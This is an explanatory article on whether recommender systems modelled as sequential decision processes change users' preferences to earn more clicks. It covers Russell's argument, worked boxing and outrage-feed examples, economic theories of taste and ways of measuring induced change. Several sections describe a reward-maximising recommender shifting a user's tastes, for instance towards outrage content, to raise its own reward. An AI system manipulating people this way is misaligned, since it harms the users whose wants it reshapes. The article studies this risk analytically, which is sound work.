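# Preference change induced by recommendation policies in sequential decision models

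## Recommendation as a sequential decision problem

A recommender system chooses which few items a person sees next from a catalogue that may hold millions. News apps, video platforms, online shops and social media all depend on such systems. Engineers mostly treat recommendation as a prediction problem, estimating how likely a person is to click on each item and putting the likeliest at the top. But people come back, and what a feed showed them yesterday may affect how they respond to it today. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have therefore modelled recommendation as a sequence of decisions, where each decision can change the situation in which the next is made. Researchers can use these models to study whether a recommender changes what its users want, and whether it gets more clicks by doing so.

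It is hard to tell from a user's behaviour whether a recommendation policy has changed her preferences. Suppose a news feed shows a boxing story to a reader who follows cookery and says she dislikes boxing. A month later, she clicks on little besides boxing. She may have liked boxing all along without realising it, or the boxing stories may have given her the taste. Or her preferences may not have changed, and the good cookery writers may have left for another site. A log of her clicks could look the same in each case.

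### The decision model

The standard tool is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. On a news feed, the state s is everything that affects what happens next, including the stories available, the time of day, and whatever in the reader determines her response. The action a is the story the feed shows, or the whole list of stories (a "slate"). The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each possible next state s′. The reward r is a number the designer assigns to the outcome, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not improve the prediction of what happens next.

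A policy is the rule the recommender uses to choose what to show, given what it has recorded so far. Comparing policies requires deciding how much future rewards count. The horizon is the number of rounds whose rewards enter the total. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each round of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a click thirty rounds from now counts about 0.04 times as much as a click today. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of rewards from that state onwards. Under the best possible policy, values obey the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest.

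$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of the second term. Suppose the reader clicks on a cookery story with probability 0.6 and on a boxing story with probability 0.2. A single boxing story moves her permanently into another state, in which she clicks on boxing with probability 0.9 and on cookery with probability 0.1. A policy that maximises expected clicks in the current round alone always shows her cookery, since 0.6 exceeds 0.2. With γ = 0.9 and no last round, that policy yields 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 expected discounted clicks, while showing boxing from the start yields 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8.3. Boxing gives the higher total whenever γ exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). Without discounting, it does so once the horizon reaches three rounds, with 2.0 expected clicks against 1.8.

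The calculation is the same whatever caused the increase from 0.2 to 0.9. The boxing story might have changed the reader's taste, or it might have drawn better boxing writers to the site and driven the cooking writers away. In both cases, the best policy shows boxing and yields 8.3 clicks.

A real feed cannot observe its users' preferences directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation. The decision-maker cannot see the state and must infer it from observations such as clicks. It maintains a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, and updates it after each observation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a closely related model, in which the user has a hidden internal state that includes preferences. The policy has access only to the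 record of past slates and choices, and a neural network uses the same record to estimate a belief about what the user prefers next.

### What platforms record and what they reward

Engineers also use "state" for the data they feed to a policy, which contains much less than the state in the formal definition. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a typical example, a table of a user's clicks in each of several categories over the last hour, the last six hours, the last day and so on. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, yet Alice is more likely to open an article on federal politics. The table omits this difference in interest,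 which affects what they click next, so it is not a state in the Markov sense.

Platforms have defined the recorded state in different ways. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system that YouTube described in 2019 used a numerical summary of the user's watch history as the state, and its action was to choose one video from roughly a million. A short-video system in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) combined a user profile with the user's interactions with the last 500 videos. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe YouTube's current two-stage system in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*. A large model first predicts the chance that a user will click, save or dismiss a piece of content, and the expected watch time. These predictions make up a large part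 of the state for a second, usually smaller model, the policy, which acts on them. All of these states reflect a user's tastes only through the behaviour those tastes have already produced.

The reward is usually some form of engagement. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) train a music feed with a reward of one point for a "like" and up to a tenth of a point for the share of the track that the user played. YouTube's engineers name "valued watch time" among their measures but keep the exact formula private. Many platform papers use the word "satisfaction" broadly. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), from a short-video platform, counts retention, time in the app and watch time among its "user satisfaction metrics". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire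 in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a related system that trains on users' questionnaire answers, but it also treats longer stays in the app as a sign of "sustained user value". That may be right, but time in the app would also rise if the feed had made its users easier to retain.

Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement measures don't count a change in preferences as good or bad. A system could therefore replace a person's preferences and still score well, as long as the person kept clicking.

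### Myopic ranking and longer horizons

A recommender is myopic if it optimises only the immediate reward, with a horizon of one step. Much deployed ranking has had this form, or something near it. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe, with Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou (a Chinese short-video company) as examples. The system predicts several responses to each item, multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and sorts the items by their totals. The weights may come from a search that aims at some longer-run measure, but the formula scores one item at a time. A contextual bandit, the usual mathematical model of one-step choice, also assumes that the next situation does not depend on what the system showed before. A bandit model of the boxing feed therefore assumes that the story did not change the reader.

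Reinforcement learning (RL), the family of methods that train a policy by trial and reward, can drop that assumption. Wu and colleagues did so at YouTube. For each candidate video, their system estimates a "lift", which is the total later reward if the user clicks on the video minus the total if the user abandons the page. It ranks videos by this lift, weighted by the chance of a click. The abandonment term is not zero because users who leave one page often come back through another. The first version beat the previous hand-built formula by 0.21% on YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. YouTube has launched the system on its watch page, its home page and Shorts. The engineers fit the lift to logged totals of later reward, so if some videos give people a new appetite for more of the same, that appetite raises the lift, but the model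 has no variable representing the change in the person.

By 2026 some large platforms regularly use this kind of training, though unevenly. Zhang and colleagues report an RL policy for YouTube's notifications, where the action may be simply whether to send one, and an RL ranking model on the home page. In late 2024 Kuaishou gave a fifth of the users of its short-video feed a system that optimises the lasting relationship between a viewer and a creator. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). *RecoMind* (2025) compares horizons more directly, testing an RL policy against a greedy one-step policy on 40 million users of a video platform. Under the RL policy people watched 8.85% more videos and made 15.81% more "long" watches, meaning ten seconds or more. This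 suggests that planning within a session increases viewing, but either better ordering of videos that people already liked or a shift in what they liked could produce these figures.

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning (RL) does not necessarily optimise long-term reward. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, use RL to tune a model that generates the next item. The reward is the score that a fixed "teacher" model gives to that item, so the objective includes no later rounds. Matveev and colleagues criticise OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, because its RL stage aligns the output with a ranking model and does not optimise long-term reward. Kuaishou has since moved towards rewards taken from real users, though these can still be rewards for a single step. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares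 the two sources and finds that user feedback raised time in the app slightly more than the reward model did (0.299% against 0.269%) but raised likes much less.

Pinterest pursues a long-term objective without optimising it directly through reinforcement learning (RL). In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) define that objective as the discounted sum of a user's future returns to the site. They argue that RL remains difficult in production because it needs vast interaction data, must choose among an enormous number of items, and relies on reward designs that may not transfer from one part of the site to another. They instead score each item by the user's saves, downloads and screenshots afterwards in the session, giving less weight to later actions. Any ordinary ranking model can train on this score,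 and these training labels give a supervised ranker a horizon of many steps. Pinterest has deployed the method on its home feed, related items, search and notifications. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking such sessions to lasting return is correlational.

Whatever the training method, the objective's time horizon limits which preference changes it can reward. Matveev and colleagues, whose study used logged data and no live users, set γ = 0.9 and end each trajectory with the session. Under that objective, a taste that takes a month to form adds to the return only through whatever part of it shows up before the listener closes the app. An objective based on weekly retention can reward slower changes. Preferences can change under either objective, since even a myopic policy can alter users' tastes when doing so doesn't increase its reward.

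### Russell's worry

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the worry about preference change in the form that most later authors adopted. He wrote that social media algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed presents. In his account, the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like to click on. He suggested that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, and that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its own reward. He also blamed such systems for the resurgence of fascism, among other things.

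This argument depends on two conditions. First, the change in the reader must raise the chance of a click on some available item, as in the boxing example, where it rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Greater predictability is not enough, because a reader who reliably ignores every story is perfectly predictable. Second, the objective or the training labels must account for later clicks, because the gain comes after the present click and otherwise cannot guide the choice of a story. Russell describes the goal as the probability of a click on the items presented, which does not by itself include later clicks.

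In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described but questioned whether current ones did. Changing people is hard, zdgroff argued, and any gain from it would probably be hard to detect amid noise and the much larger gain from showing them what they already click on. Introducing someone to a new channel may also make their clicks easier to predict without changing what they want. Another participant, reallyeli, proposed a simpler explanation for extreme feeds: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks serves it.

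The two explanations can produce the same feed. To distinguish them, reallyeli suggested offering the algorithm a choice between an item with a high chance of a click and an item with a lower chance that leaves those who do click more polarised. The invented feed offers the same kind of choice, with a 0.6 chance of a click for cookery and 0.2 for boxing. A one-step learner that knows these probabilities will show the boxing story only during random exploration.

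## What counts as a preference, and as a change in one

A preference is a comparison in which a person ranks one option, such as a story, above another, whether or not she ever has to choose between them. Economists have long disagreed about how much psychology such a ranking involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists in the 1930s dropped measurable pleasure from their theory but still took preferences to be mental evaluations that precede and guide choice.

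The worry that a feed changes what people want depends on treating preferences as psychological states. If a preference were only a pattern of clicks, a site could change its readers' preferences just by moving the boxing section to the top of the page.

A reader will click differently from one week to the next even if her ranking of stories never changes. Her beliefs may change, as when she learns that a boxing column she thought was all knockouts also prints fighters' recipes, and starts opening it for those. Her mood may change, so that she reads fight reports the evening after a quarrel at work and returns to bread recipes the next morning. She may be satiated, and skip a seventh risotto recipe after six in a row, though she would have opened it on another day. Or she may tap the boxing tab out of habit, because it sits under her thumb, although she would pick cookery if she stopped to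 think.

Moods and satiation pass, so waiting a day or two will often distinguish them from a change in preference. Waiting is less useful for ruling out changes in beliefs or habits, which can last as long as a new taste.

### Fixed tastes and growing skills

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to explain lasting changes in behaviour without any change in tastes, which they treated as stable over time and the same for everyone. In their theory, people ultimately want "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, rather than the goods they buy. They produce these commodities for themselves from goods, time and skill. The skill is a kind of "consumption capital" that grows or shrinks with use.

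For music, let M be the appreciation a listener produces in period j, t the time she spends listening, S her stock of musical skill and E her education. Then

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

Listening today adds to S, and a larger S makes an hour of listening tomorrow yield more appreciation. Each unit of appreciation therefore takes less listening as she gains experience, and she consumes more appreciation even though her utility function stays the same.

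The boxing reader fits this account easily. Suppose a five-minute cookery story gives her two units of enjoyment, while a five-minute boxing story gives her one, because she can't follow a fight. Her first boxing story explains the scoring, and every later one gives her four units. A unit of enjoyment from boxing used to take her five minutes of reading and now takes 1.25, while a unit from cookery still takes 2.5. She switches to boxing, though she values enjoyment the same as before.

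Consumption can also reduce skill, as in Stigler and Becker's example of heroin, which lowers a user's later capacity for euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria barely falls as it becomes harder to produce, heroin use rises while euphoria falls. Knockout clips might affect a reader in the same way, so that she watches more of them but gets less of a thrill. A policy with watch time as its reward would receive more reward as a result.

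They treat habit as a way to save the cost of deciding. A shopper can search for the best price before every purchase, or search occasionally and go back to the same shop in between. If a search costs C, the good costs p just after a search, and the price she pays creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase, the cheapest plan is to search once every r purchases, where r is approximately

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

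The formula can be applied to a feed, using reading time in place of money, to show how long a habit may outlast its cause. Suppose a reader usually opens the boxing section, which gives her 1% less for her reading time with each visit, and a proper look round the site takes half as long as reading a story. She should look round once every ten visits. If a superb cookery writer joins the day after she last looked, she may open nine more boxing stories before she finds out.

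Stigler and Becker said that the thesis that tastes are fixed does not allow direct proof, and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. The thesis does well by that standard when someone can measure the capital separately, for instance by quizzing the reader on how judges score a fight. Without such a measurement, an economist can attribute any change in clicks to a change in some unobserved skill, and no data could count against the explanation.

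They also argue that an advertisement leaves tastes alone and changes what the buyer believes she gets for her money, "correctly or incorrectly". Their model therefore treats a headline that falsely promises recipes on the boxing page the same way as a true one, as a fall in price. That may be adequate for predicting sales, but judging whether a feed has wronged its readers requires distinguishing between informing and deceiving them, even if their tastes never change.

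Even if tastes were fixed, the recommender would still have an incentive to influence its readers. Its policy can change their consumption capital, which is part of the state. In the hypothetical feed, the first boxing story produces the same extra clicks whether it changes the reader's taste or teaches her how boxing is scored.

### Derived and fundamental preferences

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes how standard rational choice theory distinguishes "derived" from "fundamental" preferences. A person's derived preferences are over actions, and they can change when she learns more about what the actions lead to. Her fundamental preferences are over fully specified outcomes, and the theory holds them fixed. Opening a story is an action and having read what it contains is an outcome, so the reader who discovers recipes in the boxing column has changed only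 a derived preference.

Dietrich and List think that fundamental preferences can change as well. In their model, a person ranks alternatives by the set M of properties that are "motivationally salient" to her at the time. She weakly prefers x to y exactly when the properties in M that x has weigh at least as much with her as the properties in M that y has. Her preferences can change because M can change, while the way she weighs properties stays the same.

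Their example is a choice among cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Someone thinking about both properties might rank the sweet and healthy cake first, then the one that is only healthy, then the one that is only sweet, and the cake with neither property last. If she stops thinking about health, the cake that is only sweet moves above the one that is only healthy. She has learned nothing about either cake, and she would still weigh health above sweetness if both came to mind.

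The same thing could happen on the news feed, with "useful" replacing "healthy" and "exciting" replacing "sweet". A reader who considers both properties will choose a useful cookery story over an exciting boxing story. If the feed puts a photograph of a punch or a kitchen fire on every story, she may notice only how exciting each one is, and then she will choose boxing. Dietrich and List would call this a change in her fundamental preferences, while Stigler and Becker would look for a change in price.

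Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain which properties become salient and why, and their formalism is compatible with several theories. This matters for a feed because its designers choose the pictures and headlines, and these might change M, the set of salient properties, within seconds and without lasting effect.

### What a learning method can separate

Reward-learning methods use a person's actions or answers to estimate how she would rate various outcomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would output if used at that moment to learn how she currently evaluates every possible transition. Her reward function has changed if the method would output something different at a later date. The symbol θ denotes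 her "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

On this definition, the method's ability to separate the causes of a choice determines what counts as change. Many methods assume that people are "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they choose better options more often, with a probability that depends on how much better the options are. For two stories x and y, with R as the reward and a suitable choice of units,

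$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x) - R(y))}}$$

Suppose a reader choosing between a cookery story and a boxing story picks cookery three times out of four. If the log-odds of her choices measure the difference in reward, cookery is worth 1.10 more to her (the natural logarithm of 3). After a morning of reading recipes, she picks cookery only two times out of five, and the difference falls to −0.41. By this method, her preference has reversed. A method that also counted the recipes she had just read could attribute the drop to satiation and leave her reward function unchanged.

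Errors enter the learned reward in the same way. Carroll and colleagues note that a method may infer that people prefer clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. They don't think everything that enters the learned reward should count as a change in reward. They find it strange to say that someone's reward has changed when she has only learned a fact about the world, and debatable when she no longer wants breakfast because she has just eaten it. But excluding such cases requires a method that removes them from the reward it learns, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can build one that works in general. They cite proofs that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to infer both her biases and her goals. The alternative would be to question her when she is fully informed and perfectly calm, a state nobody can reach.

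Under this definition, a platform that switched from the simple method to the one that counts recipes would find less preference change among its readers the next day, even though the readers had not changed. A figure for preference change is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the method that produced it. Still, the definition is useful for studying what a recommender will do, because a system trained on a learned reward responds to everything in that reward, including the satiation and the mistakes.

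### Changed compared with what?

People's tastes also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a feed. To say that a policy induced a change, one has to say how the person would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues do this with an "inaction policy", which always takes an action that amounts to doing nothing. Under this policy, the reward parameters θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on follow some probability distribution, which they call the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the reward if it produces a different distribution:

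$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here H is the horizon and π_noop is the inaction policy. Any other reference policy, such as random recommendation or the site's previous algorithm, can replace π_noop. The definition applies whether or not anyone intended the influence, and whether the influence was good or bad.

The choice of reference can completely change the verdict. The hypothetical reader, who gains a lasting taste for boxing from a single boxing story, now sees one story a day for thirty days. Without a feed, she would browse the web herself, with a 2% chance each day of coming across a boxing story. With a random feed, one story in ten would be about boxing. The table compares a policy that always shows boxing and one that always shows cookery against three references.

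| Reference policy | Chance of a boxing taste after 30 days | Effect of always showing boxing | Effect of always showing cookery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cookery | 0% | +100 points | 0 |
| No feed | 45% | +55 points | −45 points |
| Random feed | 96% | +4 points | −96 points |

Compared with the random feed, the policy that always shows boxing has almost no effect by the end of the month. But it moves the change from the tenth day, on average, to the first, which counts as influence because the definition compares whole sequences and not only end points. The policy that always shows cookery leaves the reader exactly as she was on the first day, but it still influences her relative to the second and third references, because without it she might well have discovered boxing.

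Carroll and colleagues face this choice in one of their examples, a feed that can show either real news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first but leaves users disillusioned. They treat showing real news as inaction because a site that ranks by upvotes, such as Reddit, would probably show it by default, but they admit that this is "somewhat arbitrary". If clickbait were the default, showing real news would be the policy that influences users, because it would spare them the disillusionment.

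"No recommendation" is also hard to define for a site that is mostly a feed, since a reader who finds it empty will go elsewhere, perhaps to another feed. It seems best to choose the reference to suit the decision. Someone deciding whether to replace an algorithm should compare the new one with the old one, and someone deciding whether children should have a feed at all should compare it with what children would do without one. Nobody can observe the same reader under both policies, so the reference path has to be estimated.

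### Offering the same menu twice

One way to test whether something in the reader has changed is to offer her the same items under the same conditions before and after, and see whether she chooses differently. This same-menu test holds the decision model's environment variables e fixed, so if her choices differ by more than chance, the difference must come from a change in her.

The test works best where the catalogue has changed. Suppose the site has hired better boxing writers and lost its best cookery writers, and the reader's clicks have moved to boxing. If she is offered stories from the old catalogue and still chooses cookery as often as she used to, her preferences have stayed the same, and the site now gives her less of what she likes. Few people want to read the same news story twice, so an experimenter can prepare two sets of similar stories in advance and randomly choose which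 set each reader sees first.

The sated reader will seem to have changed her preference if she takes the first test when she hasn't recently read any recipes and the second right after reading six for risotto. If both tests follow a day without recipes, the difference disappears. "The same conditions" must therefore include what she has recently read, along with the time of day and anything else likely to affect her mood.

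A reader who has learned a fact is harder to test, because she can't unlearn it. Suppose she learns from the feed that the boxing column prints recipes, and starts choosing it from a menu where she used to ignore it. The experimenter can equalise what she knows before and after seeing the feed by describing each story fully both times. If she picks the boxing story with recipes both times, only her derived preference has changed. Where a full description isn't practical, the experimenter can tell a second group of readers about the recipes without showing them the feed. If they then choose as she does, the fact alone is enough to explain her new choices.

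Some people have no earlier preference to measure a change against, because they form one only during the interaction. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) studies conversational shopping assistants and criticises the usual assumption that shoppers already know what they want. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), so she can't say which depth she prefers. In the paper's model, a shopper starts with preferences about only a few features and forms others during the conversation. A question is enough for a feature such as price, but for other features she needs to see examples or get a technical explanation.

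In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants went on to state a preference after 85% of the requests for examples and 75% of the requests for an explanation.

If the boot buyer took the same-menu test before and after such a conversation, her choices would differ, but it is less clear that her preferences would have changed. She might have discovered something already true of her, given her feet and the paths she walks on, or the assistant might have supplied a preference where there was none. Saracay and colleagues speak of "constructing" preferences, but they model discovery. Each simulated shopper has a target item from the start, which fixes her preferred value for every feature, and the conversation only adds to the list of features she is aware of.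 The assistant in this model therefore cannot change which item a shopper is looking for, though it can leave her unaware of some features.

In this model, choices can diverge far from a fixed preference. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3% accuracy when it received a shopper's full preferences at the start. When it had to help simulated shoppers form their preferences over five turns of conversation, they chose their target item only 27.6% of the time, partly because some could not recognise the right item when it was in front of them.

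The sweater study cannot separate discovery from construction, because it counted any stated preference as a success. An experiment could do so by showing different examples to two randomly chosen groups. If people discover preferences they already have, both groups should end up wanting similar sweaters. If the examples create the preferences, each group should end up wanting sweaters like the ones it saw, and a recommender that selects the examples would influence what its users come to want.

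The test itself may also lead the reader to form a preference, because she has to compare cookery with boxing to choose from the first menu, perhaps for the first time. Some readers should therefore see only the second menu, so that the experimenter can tell whether the first one affected the result.

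## Markov models: preference as one variable of the state

A decision model can separate a change in the reader from a change in the site if its state, s = (e, θ), has a variable for each. The environment variables e cover everything outside the reader's evaluations, such as the catalogue, the creators and the time of day. The preference parameter θ describes how she values or responds to items. For the reader of cookery and boxing stories, e changes when the good cookery writers leave, and θ changes when she starts to like boxing.

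Computer scientists call an MDP with several state variables a factored MDP. Koller and Parr (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, give each variable its own probability distribution for the next round, which depends on the action and often on only a few of the current variables. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of the whole next state. For a feed with two variables,

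$$P(e', \theta' \mid e, \theta, a) = P(e' \mid e, \theta, a)\; P(\theta' \mid e, \theta, a)$$

The product assumes that e and θ influence each other only from one round to the next. If a writer could join the site and win the reader over in the same round, the second factor would also have to depend on e′.

### Direct and indirect effects

To define what an action changes, Koller and Parr compare it with a default action d. The effects of an action are the variables whose next-round distribution differs from the one under d. On a feed, d might be showing a random item, or nothing. An action a then directly alters θ if, in at least one state,

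$$P(\theta' \mid e, \theta, a) \neq P(\theta' \mid e, \theta, d)$$

and it directly alters e if the same inequality holds for e′. A boxing story that gives the reader a taste for boxing alters θ. A boxing story whose page views persuade the editor to hire another boxing writer alters e. One story may do both.

This test covers only the next round. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives the example of a network of machines, where the default is to do nothing and each other action gets one machine working. Such an action directly affects only that machine, but machines influence their neighbours, so it can also affect a neighbour one round later. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) states the same limit for the diagrams used with these models, where a missing arrow between two variables rules out only a one-stage influence.

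An action can therefore change a reader's preferences, θ, indirectly. Suppose a boxing story has no direct effect on her preferences, but half the time its page views lead the site to hire a boxing columnist. While he is there, his headlines give her a 20% chance in each round of acquiring a taste for boxing. The chance that the story has changed her taste is zero after one round, 10% after two and 18% after three, and it eventually approaches 50%. Detecting such effects requires comparing the whole later course of θ after the action with its course after the default. The definition of induced preference change makes the same comparison for whole policies.

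Several recent models of recommendation include indirect effects. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a person's opinion depends on her original opinion, on the opinions of people she is connected to, and, if she clicks, on the recommended item. For someone who doesn't click, the next opinion is

$$x_k = (1-b)\,x_0 + b\,\bar{x}_{k-1}$$

where x₀ is her original opinion, x̄ is the weighted opinion of her contacts and b is a number that sets their influence. Her contacts' opinions are part of her environment. If b is 0.3 and the feed moves their average by 0.5, her own opinion moves by 0.15 in the next round, although she clicked on nothing.

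Creators can pass on effects in the same way. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), creators influence only the users who see their content, and they get feedback only from those users. The recommender therefore determines who influences whom. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, represent each user by a vector u and each creator by a vector v, all of length 1. When the system recommends a creator to a user, her vector becomes

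$$u' = \frac{u + \eta\, f(v,u)\, v}{\lVert u + \eta\, f(v,u)\, v \rVert}$$

Here η sets the speed of change, and f is positive if she likes the creator's content and negative if she dislikes it. Her vector therefore turns towards creators she likes and away from those she dislikes. Creators' vectors also turn towards users who like them and away from users who don't. So one recommendation can change both θ and e, and the changed creator influences whoever sees his work in the next round.

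Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and the vectors don't change too fast, users and creators almost always end up in at most two clusters with opposite tastes. The proof shows that from almost any starting point, some finite run of recommendations leads to such clusters. That run has a positive probability, so it happens eventually, and the clusters then last forever. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. It also applies to a feed that recommends creators at random, so random recommendation is a less neutral reference policy than it sounds.

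### An example with two states

In a simple example, a feed contains ordinary stories and outrage stories, which are written to make people angry. In state 0, the reader clicks on an ordinary story with probability 0.4 and on an outrage story with probability 0.1. Showing her one outrage story moves the system to state 1 permanently, whether or not she clicks. In state 1, she clicks on an ordinary story with probability 0.2 and on an outrage story with probability 0.6.

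Over H rounds, ordinary stories throughout yield 0.4H expected clicks, and outrage stories throughout yield 0.1 + 0.6(H − 1).

| Rounds (H) | Ordinary throughout | Outrage throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

When at least three rounds remain, outrage yields more clicks in total than ordinary stories. The best policy then shows outrage immediately and in every later round, because each round of delay yields 0.4 clicks instead of the 0.6 from a round in state 1. With a discount factor γ and no last round, ordinary stories yield 0.4/(1 − γ) in total and outrage yields 0.1 + 0.6γ/(1 − γ), so outrage is better when γ exceeds 0.6.

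### The same numbers read twice

As in the boxing story, the calculation is the same whatever caused the change. State 1 might represent a change in taste, where the catalogue is the same but the reader now wants outrage and finds ordinary news dull.

State 1 might also represent a change in the catalogue while the reader's taste stays fixed. In that case, creators learned from the site's first outrage story that the feed will promote outrage, so they filled the catalogue with better outrage stories, and the best writers of ordinary stories switched to writing them too.

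In symbols, state 0 is (e₀, θ₀) on both readings. State 1 is (e₀, θ₁) on the taste reading and (e₁, θ₀) on the catalogue reading. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, define a relabelling of an MDP as a one-to-one matching f of its states with those of another MDP, together with a one-to-one matching g of the actions in each state, such that

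$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = p'\big(f(s'), r \mid f(s), g_s(a)\big)$$

Every next state and reward must have the same probability in both models. Joosten and Küfer show that the optimal policies then correspond one to one, since a relabelling only renames states and actions. For the feed, it is enough to match (e₀, θ₁) with (e₁, θ₀) and leave everything else unchanged. On both readings, the best policy over ten rounds is to show outrage in every round, which yields 5.5 expected clicks.

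An algorithm that solves the model uses only the probabilities and the rewards. It would find the same policy if the states were numbered instead of named. The distinction between the reader and her environment comes from the modeller's labels.

A trained system may lose the distinction between kinds of change even if the model has a separate variable for each. Suppose the first outrage story always changes the reader's taste, the catalogue or both, that no change reverses, and that any of these changes produces the click rates of state 1. The variables e and θ then have four combinations, but the three that involve some change have the same rewards and never lead back to the fourth. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how to merge states that are equivalent in this way. The best policy for the smaller model is also the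 best for the full model. A recommender that compresses its state to save computation could therefore discard the difference between a changed reader and a changed catalogue without reducing its expected clicks.

### Three places for θ

Researchers who agree that a variable represents preferences still put it in different parts of the model. Let q(θ, a) be the probability that a reader with preferences θ clicks on story a. On the taste reading, q(θ₀, outrage) is 0.1 and q(θ₁, outrage) is 0.6.

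The state can include θ, as above, with a reward of 1 for each click. *RecoMind*, the video system whose test compared an RL policy with a greedy one, does roughly this. Its state combines a user embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the user's interests) with the latest recommended items and the user's feedback on them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans instead treat θ as a hidden parameter of the transition function. In their model, the state contains only what the platform records, such as clicks, and the reward is a fixed function of that record. The user's interests are not part of the state, but they affect which state comes next. For the outrage feed, the state could be "clicked" or "did not click", and q(θ, a) would be the probability of moving to "clicked".

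θ can also be a parameter of the reward function. Carroll and colleagues do this in what they call a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has a whole family of reward functions, one for each value of θ, and lets actions change θ. The reader's reward for an outrage story would be 0.1 before the change and 0.6 after it. To get predictions about clicks from these rewards, one has to add an assumption about behaviour, such as that she clicks with a probability equal to the reward.

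| Placement of θ | What the first outrage story changes | Reward in each round |
|---|---|---|
| In the state | The state, from (e₀, θ₀) to (e₀, θ₁) | 1 for a click, 0 for none |
| In the transition function | The chance of moving to "clicked" | 1 for "clicked", 0 otherwise |
| In the reward function | The reward function, from R_θ₀ to R_θ₁ | R_θ(a), set equal to q(θ, a) |

With these choices, all three versions predict the same click probabilities, because they share q and the rule by which θ changes. In each, the chance that the reader clicks on all of the first three outrage stories is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. We therefore can't tell which placement is right from a log of clicks, however long it is.

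One version can often be translated into another. Carroll and colleagues show that a DR-MDP that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step becomes an ordinary MDP once the state includes the current θ. For other ways of scoring, they put the whole history in the state and give the entire reward at the end. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) similarly treats an unknown transition function as a hidden variable, which turns the problem into a POMDP. That paper assumes the transition function never changes, so a version for the outrage feed would also need a rule for how θ changes.

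A separate reward function for each θ makes it easier to express how the reader's original preferences would rate the outrage stories she clicks on later, although clicks alone are not enough to decide whether that rating should count. Carroll and colleagues argue that putting θ in the state does not settle this either, because someone still has to choose which θ to use when scoring each step.

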